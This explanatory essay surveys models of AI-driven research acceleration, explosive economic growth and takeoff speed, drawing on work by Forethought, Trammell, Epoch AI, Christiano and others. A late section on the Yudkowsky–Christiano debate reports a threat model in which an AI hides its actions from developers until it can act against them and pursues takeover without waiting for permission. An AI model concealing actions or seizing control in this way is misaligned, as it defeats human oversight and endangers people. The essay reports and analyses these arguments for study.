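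A bS of 1 is also the point at which fully automated software research, on its own, changes from slowing down to speeding up, so small errors in the estimate matter a great deal. The table uses 1/bS, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles, and again assumes that software efficiency at first triples every year.

| Doublings of software per doubling of research | Singularity from software alone | Sum of terms with 5% automation elsewhere |
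|---|---|---|
| 2 | after 1.8 years | 2.33 |
| 1.2 | after 5.5 years | 1.53 |
| 1 | never | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.83 |

Forethought considers values from 0.5 to 2 reasonable, after allowing for limited compute for experiments. This range is based on estimates for particular kinds of software, such as 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 1.4 for image recognition. With 5 percent automation elsewhere, growth is faster than exponential if the true value is above 0.67. At 0.5 it isn't, but it would be if automation elsewhere rose to 8 percent.

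Forethought estimates about a 50 percent chance that software alone would sustain an acceleration. This estimate doesn't independently support the simulation, because Forethought's note builds on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of the later paper's four authors.

### The time it takes to build a successor

All these equations treat AI as improving continuously, but real AI improves in steps, because someone has to design, train and test a new model before it can help with the next one. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

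If S starts at 1 and grows according to dS/dt = S², it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the improvement instead arrives in generations, one per unit of time, and each adds S² to S, then S is only 2 after one unit of time. Over the next four generations it rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is far faster than exponential, and the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but S is always finite. However much each generation improves on the last, S can't reach infinity unless the generation times also shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

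Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. He finds it plausible that AI progress would go from its present exponential rate to a much faster one, with a period of faster-than-exponential growth in between, and then level off at some ceiling. A singularity in a continuous model may therefore correspond to a large but finite speed-up, which could still be dangerous. If AI research ran ten times as fast as it does with people, each year would bring a decade of progress.

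### Dividing research among millions of workers

The models also assume that research can make use of any number of workers. Most allow for some duplicated work, so doubling the number of researchers might speed up progress by only 50 percent, for example. But they assume that each further doubling will add another 50 percent, however many researchers there already are.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. Doubling all of a factory's inputs at least doubles its output, because the factory can duplicate what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. And no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

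AI research has the same problem, because each training run includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any of them. Researchers also can't run every possible experiment at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Tools for dividing up and combining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, raise this ceiling. What happens after automation depends on how quickly they do so:

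- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the number of effective researchers, the usual models are right.
- If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technological frontier, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

For example, suppose bS is 0.5, AI does all software research, and software at first triples every year. With no ceiling, the singularity comes after 1.8 years. If the ceiling applies from the start and rises in proportion to S^0.75, the singularity comes after 3.6 years. If the ceiling rises in proportion to S^0.5, software keeps tripling every year and there is no singularity.

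Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. He still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. He notes that AI researchers could be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs directly. Making each AI more intelligent could also speed up research.

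Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. A researcher who goes from writing code by hand to directing three or four AI agents gains a lot, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks for agents every day. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose similar solutions. The article predicts that such friction will make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight. However, much of its evidence concerns people supervising agents and would matter less if AI could decide what to work on.

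The article bases part of its argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that applies the weak-link argument to a single job. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly, research overall would be only five times as fast. Something like this has already happened at Anthropic, where checking code became the constraint once Claude was writing most of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it limits AI's contribution only until AI can do the checking too.

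### Whether experiments need more compute

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and automating their work doesn't provide it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

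How much this limits an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. Another estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. Suppose AI makes this third of the inputs free and unlimited while compute for experiments stays the same. By the formula for free tasks, research effort then rises 1.5-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, 3.4-fold if it is 0.75, and without limit if it is 1 or more.

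If the elasticity is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up research no more than increasing both staff and compute by 50 percent would today. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest randomly varying how much staff and compute research teams get, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would work with twice as much of either.

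A better algorithm may also be of little use without a larger training run. As Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the biggest efficiency gains appear only at large scale. For an extreme case, Cunningham and colleagues write capability as

C = min(A, T) · T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing. In such a world, automated research could discover excellent algorithms and capability would still stop rising until someone built more data centers.

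Past data can't establish whether we live in that world, because developers were increasing compute very fast and so had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they would look for different algorithms.

Data could also limit this speedup. Some researchers attribute most algorithmic progress to better training data, and filtering the existing data probably gives only a one-time improvement. But AI could help make new data, especially problems whose answers a computer can check.

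### How strong the feedback loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the loop from existing data. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing, and call this self-sustaining acceleration. It occurs if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, or the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort
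- the gain in research effort for each extra point on Epoch's capabilities index
- the number of index points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold (one unit of its natural logarithm)

The return to research is set to 1, because efficiency, staff and compute for experiments have each grown about 3-fold a year. The last quantity is about 6.5, so self-sustaining acceleration requires each index point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

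The actual productivity gain per point seems to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was little evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey at Anthropic, staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a gain of about 12-fold over the same period.

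Fourfold is probably too high, since people overestimate how much AI helps them and staff time is only one of the inputs to research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. But other estimates put growth in algorithmic efficiency at 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, which would double the return to research. The product of the three quantities, which measures the strength of the loop, then varies widely:

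| Productivity gain from AI | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | Efficiency grows 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 1.18 |

With the highest figure for each, the loop is already above the threshold. They are unlikely to both be right, but the table shows that the conclusion depends on both the survey and the uncertain efficiency figure. In a note on METR's website, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The loop also seems to be getting stronger, because recent capability gains have helped researchers more than earlier ones did.

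A strong feedback loop in AI research might not have a large effect on GDP. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms whose results a computer can check, from the broad ones that most other work requires. AI could keep improving at the narrow kind without getting much better at the rest. A speed-up can also end quickly if AI helps with only part of the research. If an algorithm has two steps that each use half the compute, eliminating one step's compute doubles the algorithm's efficiency, but that step can't yield any further gains.

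### What the companies report

The most detailed evidence comes from companies that sell AI, and most of it is self-reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. It also compares Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude's choice was better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. Anthropic, which also publishes an index of how far it has automated its research, has found no sustained twofold acceleration.

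OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI agents that write code had grown 100-fold in six months. That shows how much the company values the agents, but it measures an input to research, not its output. The growth could even mean that the return to research is falling. If such agents account for 5 percent of research spending and keep growing at that pace, total research effort grows about 4.5-fold a year instead of 3-fold. The return then drops from 1 to about 0.7, unless algorithms are also improving faster.

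OpenAI's results on its own research tasks are closer to a measure of output. Its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled from March to October 2026, but only to 46 percent. The company chose the tasks and estimated the success rates itself, and completing a task doesn't necessarily speed up a whole research program.

METR's study of Anthropic is the nearest thing to an outside check, though it relied on the company's data. Its finding that capability was growing 1.9 times as fast as before may seem to contradict a loop strength below 1, but a loop can speed up progress without sustaining an acceleration. If the strength of the loop is L, and L stays below 1, capability eventually grows

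1 / (1 − L)

times as fast as it would with no loop. Each improvement in AI leads to a further improvement L times as large, and the formula adds up the series 1 + L + L² and so on.

| Strength of the loop (L) | Eventual speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.28 | 1.4-fold |
| 0.42 | 1.7-fold |
| 0.56 | 2.3-fold |
| 0.9 | 10-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

METR attributes about 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up to AI, a factor of roughly 1.7. If the loop had no effect before the speed-up, and the speed-up is complete, the loop's strength is about 0.42, well within the range of the other estimates. The true strength could be greater, because the full effect takes several generations of models to appear and AI's share of the research is still growing.

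Even an accurate measurement of L would apply only to the present. Ord points out that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on returns at every later level of capability, so a singularity isn't guaranteed if L is above 1 today or ruled out if it is below 1. He suggests that AI companies should also have to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

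## Growth when machines can do all the work

If machines could do all physical and mental work, growth could speed up even without faster research, because an economy could build more workers just as it builds more factories. How much growth would speed up depends mainly on what the machines cost and how much they produce.

### Why labour holds growth down

People can turn part of this year's output into next year's machines, but since the demographic transition, higher output hasn't led to more workers. Investment therefore runs into diminishing returns. Suppose output is Y = A · K^(1/3) · L^(2/3), with technology A and labour L constant. Capital K is worth 3.5 times annual output, people invest 25 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Investment adds 7.1 percent to the capital stock each year and wear removes 5 percent, so capital initially grows by about 2 percent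 a year. Output grows only a third as fast, so capital rises relative to output. Once capital is worth five times annual output, all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. By then output has risen by 20 percent.

As Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain, rich economies have avoided this by making workers about 2 percent more productive each year. If machines could replace labour entirely, output would instead be proportional to capital:

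Y = A · K

growth = saving rate × A − depreciation rate

Here A is output per unit of capital, or roughly how many machines one machine can build in a year.

| | Today's ratio | Machine yields its own cost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per unit of capital (A) | 0.29 | 1 |
| Share of output reinvested | 25% | 50% |
| Depreciation | 5% | 5% |
| Growth per year | 2.1% | 45% |
| Doubling time | 33 years | 1.9 years |

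At today's ratio of output to capital, full automation would only keep growth from slowing. Reinvesting half of output would raise growth to 9 percent. Even at today's saving rate, growth would reach 20 percent if machines produced output equal to their own cost within a year.

If technology keeps improving the machines, the growth rate rises. Starting from the first column, growth would reach 30 percent after about 80 years if A rose by 2 percent a year, or after 17 years if it rose by 10 percent. Output then grows faster than exponentially, but it does not become infinite in finite time.

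Labour's share of income falls towards zero in this model, but Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall. If people remain even slightly different from machines, abundant capital makes human work more valuable. If the two are interchangeable, better robots can lower wages by drawing investment away from the equipment that people use. In one version, with capital's weight at one third, wages rise only if people's productivity grows more than half as fast as the robots'.

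Machines might also be able to build other machines but not replace people in services. Capital could then grow by 45 percent a year while consumption grew by only about 13 percent, again with a weight of one third for capital.

### How fast machines could reproduce themselves

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate how cheap an AI worker would have to be for this kind of growth to reach 30 percent a year. In their model, people invest in both AI workers and ordinary capital, and technology stays constant. The condition is

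c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of an AI that does one person's work and s is the saving rate. With 25 percent saving, the AI must cost less than about $21,000. They estimate a cost of $15,000, assuming that the software is as efficient as the human brain and that the brain does 10^15 operations a second. That estimate covers chips and electricity but no robot body, and they mention that industrial robots cost around $100,000 each.

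In the same model, growth is proportional to s / c^0.7, so we can work out what the bodies would do to it:

| Cost per AI worker | What it covers | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | Computing only | 38% | 2.2 years |
| $65,000 | Computing, plus a robot for every second worker | 13% | 5.5 years |
| $115,000 | Computing, plus a robot for every worker | 9% | 8.0 years |
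| $150,000 | Computing only, if the brain does 10^16 operations a second | 7.5% | 9.6 years |

These rates leave out depreciation, which would lower all of them. But a robot that worked around the clock could work as many hours as about four people, which would cut the cost of the body to $25,000 per worker and raise growth in the third row to 19 percent. Mass production should also make robots cheaper, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years. It therefore seems plausible that machines could double in number every few years at prices not far below today's, if someone first develops software that can do all the work.

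Full automation could be profitable long before robots were cheap enough to make growth explosive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a robot is worth building once it costs less than twice the capital per worker, if capital's weight is one third. The United States has about $70 trillion of capital and 165 million workers, so the threshold would be about $850,000, assuming robots last as long as other capital. At that price, the formula above gives growth of only 2 percent.

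The fastest-growing stock of machines today is AI chips. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use has doubled about every ten months for six years. With brain-like software, the stock in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI workers. If it keeps growing at that pace, it could run 165 million, as many as the US labour force, in a little over three years. But the rest of the economy still builds the chip factories, and it can do so this quickly only because computing equipment is a small part of its output. Trammell and Korinek report little sign that machines are driving their own growth in the supply chains for robots and computers.

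Davidson points out that biological populations can grow by more than 30 percent a year, so no general law prevents complex systems from growing that fast. But robots would need mines, refineries and power plants that grew along with them, whereas living things grow in surroundings that already supply their materials.

### The arguments for explosive growth

In 2021 Davidson imagined Google announcing robots that could do any human task at lower cost. More output would then lead to more robots, restarting the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke. He put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would cause explosive growth at more than a third. Multiplying the two gives a chance of explosive growth of more than 10 percent. In an appendix to his report, he puts that chance at about 30 percent by 2100.

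Davidson took seriously the objection that a sector about to transform the economy should already be visible in the statistics. The economist William Nordhaus had proposed seven tests for this, such as whether capital's share of income was rising quickly. On US data up to 2014, five tests pointed away from explosive growth, and the trends in the other two were so slow that it would arrive around 2100. Davidson concluded that explosive growth was less likely before 2040, but hardly changed his view of the period after 2050. Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 doesn't change the results.

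Erdil and Besiroglu add a condition for faster-than-exponential growth when machines do research as well as production. Let output rise with the number of machines as K^β. They use an estimate for the US economy that 1 percent more research effort eventually improves technology by about 0.32 percent. Growth then keeps accelerating if

β + 0.32 > 1

so β has to be above 0.68. In other words, doubling all the machines has to raise output by at least 60 percent. Building an exact copy of every factory should raise it by 100 percent, unless something else runs short.

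"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" considers nine counterarguments, from regulation to mistakes in GDP statistics, and judges each "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. Yet it puts the odds of explosive growth at about even, given AI that can do nearly all work. The chance that at least one of the nine prevents it is higher than the chance for any single one. But it is lower than if the nine were independent, because AI that is good at overcoming one obstacle would probably be good at overcoming others.

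Their estimate for unknown bottlenecks shows how rough these odds are. World growth has accelerated by about one and a half orders of magnitude since farming began, and has run into one new bottleneck, population. A simple statistical rule applied to this single case gives a 40 percent chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower the figure by judgment, because they can't find a specific resource that would run out before then.

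Another difficulty is what the extra output would consist of. Doubling the number of people can double output without making anyone richer, because there are also twice as many consumers. But if only people consume, doubling the number of AI workers can double output only if each person wants twice as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standards of the rich would multiply output many times without new inventions. This argument supports a large increase in output better than it supports endless growth.

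### Epoch AI's simulation

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates the path to full automation as well as what follows it. It has three parts:

- AI development turns spending on chips and research into effective compute.
- Automation turns effective compute into tasks that AI can do and digital workers to do them.
- The economy turns the work of people, AI and machines into output, some of which pays for more AI.

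The share of tasks AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If automating the last remaining task takes five orders of magnitude more compute than automating the first, for example, each tenfold increase in compute automates a fifth of the tasks that remained at the start. A hypothetical planner who knows this relationship chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

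Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and passes 30 percent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 percent. The formula for free tasks makes the first result less surprising. At GATE's default elasticity of substitution, about 0.6, output would rise 2.5-fold if 30 percent of spending became free and everyone affected moved to other tasks. Spread over five years, that is 20 percent a year. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, output would rise 1.7-fold, or 11 percent a year over the same period.

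Potlogea and Ho then combine three obstacles. Developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see a 50 percent chance that AI will never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and displaced workers can't switch tasks. With all three, growth is 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation and still becomes explosive near full automation.

In the default simulation, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Simulated AI investment in 2025 is $25 trillion, about 60 times the total capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta that year. Adding investors' uncertainty and the limited rewards for research to the model lowers initial AI investment from 24 to 15 percent of world output, still far above the real level. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little, but it could equally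 be evidence that the model is wrong.

One likely reason for the gap is how GATE represents uncertainty. Investors in the model may doubt that AI will ever automate everything, but they know how much compute full automation would take if it is possible. Real investors don't know that amount to within several orders of magnitude. They also have to worry about competitors, taxes and whether robots will work.

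GATE's projections may also be too cautious because they leave out AI's effect on research outside AI. Once AI does every task, growth therefore settles at a rate set by capital accumulation alone, as in the equation Y = A · K. The developers left out other research partly because including it would often send output to infinity, which their method can't handle.

### What caps the final level

Growth of 30 percent a year would multiply energy use about 14-fold in a decade if energy per unit of output stayed the same. People now use about 20 terawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up, so built-up land could grow about 67-fold.

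| Limit, if use grows in step with output | Room to grow | At 3% growth | At 10% | At 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable land | 67-fold | 142 years | 44 years | 16 years |
| Sunlight Earth absorbs | 6,000-fold | 294 years | 91 years | 33 years |

At such growth rates, assumptions about energy use have little effect on when the economy would reach the energy limit. Erdil and Besiroglu put current use at about 0.1 percent of incoming sunlight in one passage and 0.01 percent in another, but this tenfold difference moves the date by only nine years. Using 2 percent less energy per unit of output each year would delay it by less than three years.

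Waste heat would become a problem sooner if the energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels. After about 16 years at 30 percent growth, it would equal 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by roughly 0.6 degrees, not counting climate feedbacks.

These limits would not stop explosive growth from starting, but it could last only a few decades unless each unit of output used far less energy and land. Taller buildings can provide more floor space on the same land, and a better computer program can be worth more without using more electricity. The limits therefore restrict the economy's physical size more tightly than its value.

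Scarce resources would also slow growth well before they ran out. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today. In their model with a fixed resource, output growth eventually equals the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the resource's share of income. At a share of 5 percent, TFP growth of 1 percent a year leads to output growth of 20 percent a year. If the share rose to 30 percent because land or energy became scarce, the same TFP growth would raise output by only 3.3 percent a year.

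Minerals are less likely to permanently limit growth. The rare-earth metals in electronics occur at low concentrations throughout Earth's crust, so Trammell and Korinek expect the supply to last as long as there is enough energy to mine and refine them. The more immediate constraint is how quickly companies can open mines.

### What slows the approach

Construction time lowers the growth rate without capping output. Take the fast case from the start, in which each machine yields its own cost in a year and owners reinvest half, but let new machines arrive only after a delay:

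| Extra construction time | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.9 years |
| 1 year | 33% | 2.5 years |
| 2 years | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 5 years | 17% | 4.3 years |

Erdil and Besiroglu find that delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly in their model. In this example, though, a two-year delay brings growth below the 30 percent threshold. Growth would still be faster than the roughly 10 percent a year that China sustained while catching up with richer countries.

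Building faster also costs more, because suppliers have to expand at the same time. In GATE, adding an amount I to a capital stock K costs

I + a · I² / (2K)

where a is roughly the number of years in which the economy could double its capital without serious strain. If a is 2, adding 7 percent to the capital stock in a year costs 7 percent extra, and adding 30 percent costs 30 percent extra. Today's shortages of power and memory chips are small examples of the same problem.

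Regulation can slow growth or cap it. Slow permits for mines and power plants delay growth, as construction time does, while a law that reserves certain tasks for people creates a lasting weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if a quarter of tasks stayed human and the elasticity of substitution were one third, automating the rest would still raise output eightfold. They consider that enough for explosive growth if it happens in under a decade, though it would actually have to happen in under eight years. Spread over 30 years, an eightfold rise averages only 7 percent a year.

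They doubt that governments could hold back such a valuable technology for decades. England banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but from the 1780s to the 1840s people often smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints, and the government eventually repealed the bans. Davidson adds that a single country without such restrictions would be enough for explosive growth. That country would still need chips, minerals and machines from abroad until it could produce them all itself, so restrictions elsewhere could slow it down.

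## Benign and catastrophic paths for output

Most models of full automation leave out the possibility that the machines could harm people on a large scale, but a chart that Wynne and Derr published in June 2025 includes it. It shows US output per person since 1870 and four paths from 2024 to 2050. The first path continues the growth trend of 1.9 percent a year, and the second adds a modest boost from AI. In the third, labelled "Singularity: Benign", output shoots upward as machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends. In the fourth, "Singularity: Extinction", output falls to zero. Wynne and Derr use "singularity" in its popular sense.

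### Two lines without a model

Wynne and Derr call the red and purple lines hypothetical and see little evidence for giving either much weight. They consider the green line more reasonable.

The political scientist Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that the two singularity lines aren't based on any model, regression or spreadsheet. He thinks a central bank shouldn't publish "stories with axes". Wynne and Derr don't claim to have calculated the lines, but people often see a chart without the article around it. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* reports that this one circulated widely among investors. It also quotes Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, who says the chart lacks a path on which AI turns out to be "a damp squib" and the investment bubble bursts or deflates. In the long run that path would look much like the orange line, though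 a crash could push output below trend for some years.

Sources give different growth rates for the green line. In the article, productivity growth rises by 0.3 percentage points for a decade, which would raise growth from 1.9 to 2.2 percent. But Thornhill, in *Who's right about AI*, gives 2.1 percent for ten years, Richey describes a boost of 0.2 points, which also implies 2.1 percent, and Moneywise gives both 2.1 percent and 0.3 points. All three describe the chart, so the line is probably labeled 2.1 percent. The label and the text would agree if the trend were 1.8 percent rather than 1.9.

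The discrepancy hardly affects the result. US output per person was about $86,000 in 2024, so a boost of 0.3 points would add about $4,200 a year by 2050, and a boost of 0.2 points would add about $2,800. Both amounts fit Wynne and Derr's "few thousand dollars".

| Path from 2024 | Output per person in 2050 (2024 = 1) | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Trend, 1.9% a year | 1.63 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 points more for ten years | 1.68 | 0.75 |
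| 1.5 points more for ten years (Goldman Sachs's median) | 1.89 | 0.9 |
| 15% a year | 38 | 5.2 |
| 30% a year | 917 | 9.8 |

Output does not double by 2050 on any of the first three paths. To give the fourth row, growth would have to stay at 15 percent for 26 years, a rate that the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues reaches for one year.

The red line goes beyond the last row. Richey shows it leaving the trend right after 2027, but a curve that reaches infinity in 2050 can look ordinary for a long time. In the family dy/dt = y^(1+e), a curve that starts at today's growth rate and becomes infinite after 26 years has an e of about 2. Its growth rate would be 3 percent in 2034, 5 percent in 2040 and 10 percent in 2045. In 2034 output per person would be only 5 percent above trend.

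### Christiano's doubling test

AI researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. As AI Impacts notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed a test based on economic output. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year one. "Gradual" is closer to what he means than "slow", which is confusing because the economy would still go from ordinary growth to doubling every year within a decade or so.

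Suppose AI can fully replace people, so that world output is AI output plus the output of the rest of the economy. The rest of the economy starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year. In the first case, AI output starts at 1.35 and triples every year. In the second, it starts at 0.06 and grows fivefold every year.

| Year | World output, AI triples yearly | World output, AI grows fivefold yearly |
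|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 107 | 103 |
| 2 | 118 | 108 |
| 3 | 146 | 117 |
| 4 | 222 | 150 |
| 5 | 444 | 303 |

Output doubles between years 4 and 5 in both cases. The first takeoff passes the test because output has already grown 2.2-fold over the preceding four years, while the second fails because output has grown only 1.5-fold. The threshold is AI output growth of about 3.2-fold a year.

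In the family dy/dt = y^(1+e), a one-year doubling can directly follow a four-year one only if e is 2, which makes each doubling a quarter as long as the last. Any smaller e passes the test. Roodman's curve for world output, with an e of 0.56, passes easily even though it reaches infinity in finite time. The smooth version of the Dallas Fed's red line is almost exactly on the boundary.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI might hardly show up in GDP until it is close to transforming the world. Christiano used the example of AI output that triples every year in his reply. He also raised his estimate of the chance of failing his test from an earlier 30 percent to 40–50 percent, with almost all of that probability now on paths close to the boundary. He put the chance of a sudden leap with almost no warning at less than 10 percent.

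Christiano's main reason for expecting a slower takeoff than in this simple model is that people and AI complement each other. If AI is good at short tasks and people are still needed for long ones, together they produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, and output rises earlier. Christiano gives perhaps a 30 percent chance that this effect alone would be enough for the takeoff to clearly count as slow. Another participant considers the effect small enough to ignore, so they disagree partly about the elasticity of substitution between people and AI.

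The result of the test also depends on how we measure AI output. According to the newsletter Import AI, the paper *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* by Anton Korinek and others adjusts US AI output for improvements in quality. By that measure, output grew by 2,271 percent in 2025, doubling about every 80 days. But the price of a given level of AI capability fell almost as fast as output rose, so revenue grew far less.

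| Measure of AI output | Growth in 2025 | Result if it continued |
|---|---|---|
| US spending on AI computing | 2.4-fold | passes |
| Revenue of the leading AI companies | 4.7-fold | fails |
| Output adjusted for quality | 24-fold | fails |

The revenue figure is Todd's. The table shows that two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether the takeoff was gradual. It isn't a forecast, because none of the three rates is likely to last until AI produces as much as humans do. Christiano expected some plausible measures to show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on the value assigned to AI's research on AI.

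### Danger before growth

Christiano's test assumes that AI will greatly increase output before it becomes powerful enough to be an extreme danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, rejects this assumption in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate. He expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his earlier debate about takeoff speed, in 2008, with Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the arrival of farming or industry.

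One of Yudkowsky's reasons is regulation. If companies can design a vaccine in a day but take years to get permission to sell it, designing it in an hour adds nothing to GDP. He says the company that ends the world might have software for a truly self-driving car, but regulators would approve the car several years too late. Regulation would not delay an AI trying to take over in the same way, because the AI would not wait for permission.

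He also expects sharp thresholds. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but grows without limit if each produces 1.001. Chimpanzees have most of the brain structures that humans have but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its actions from its developers would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide all of them might act against them. The developers would then see no small-scale version of the disaster beforehand.

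Christiano replies that earlier systems could do nearly the same things more slowly. If one AI can improve itself to an extreme level within a day, an AI from years before could have done it in a month, and would have done so first. He expects AI to make research twice as fast, then twice as fast again perhaps six months later, and so on. AI would therefore overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, rather than thousands of times faster.

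By then, he argued, companies would have invested so much that no small project could leap ahead of them. And if a world-ending system could appear suddenly, so should products that earn $100 billion a year. Regulation wouldn't prevent this everywhere, because some countries would let companies build factories, robots and power lines. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in a year before any catastrophe, though he conceded that this sign might come too late to be useful.

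The debate produced few predictions that anyone could check in advance. Yudkowsky's position allows AI to earn a lot of money or very little before a catastrophe, and Christiano complained that it ruled out almost nothing. Events by 2026 gave both sides some support. Christiano expected investment in AI to rise into the trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky's model all but ruled out. Four companies alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, so investment is much closer to what Christiano expected.

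Yudkowsky's predictions about output have so far been closer to correct than Christiano's. He expected bureaucratic obstacles to keep most of AI's benefits out of GDP. According to Moneywise, economists at Goldman Sachs still found no meaningful link between AI adoption and productivity across the economy in March 2026. But slow adoption explains this at least as well as regulation does, and Christiano never expected a large effect this early.

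Progress was also faster than Christiano guessed, though not in the sudden way that Yudkowsky described. In 2021 Christiano suggested that Codex, OpenAI's coding model, might start out earning less than $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually, which would have brought it to at most $320 million a year by 2026. Anthropic alone would earn about twice that from coding if coding made up only 1 percent of its $65 billion in annualized revenue.

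### Why output is a poor guide to catastrophe

Output can rise until the day of a catastrophe. Suppose two economies both grow by 15 percent a year, but one is safe and the other has a 1 percent chance of human extinction every year. The second has a 23 percent chance of extinction by 2050, yet the two have identical GDP figures until an extinction happens. Extrapolating past output can't reveal the danger, because all the data come from a world in which people survived. Interest rates might rise before a catastrophe, since people who expect either a boom or extinction have less reason to save.

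Another problem with the purple line is that GDP per person is undefined once there are no people, because it would be zero output divided by zero people. If machines kept producing and we counted their output, GDP per person would rise towards infinity as the population shrank. The line for extinction would then look like the line for abundance until the last person died. Wynne and Derr's line at zero is a reasonable picture of human welfare, but it isn't a forecast of GDP per person.

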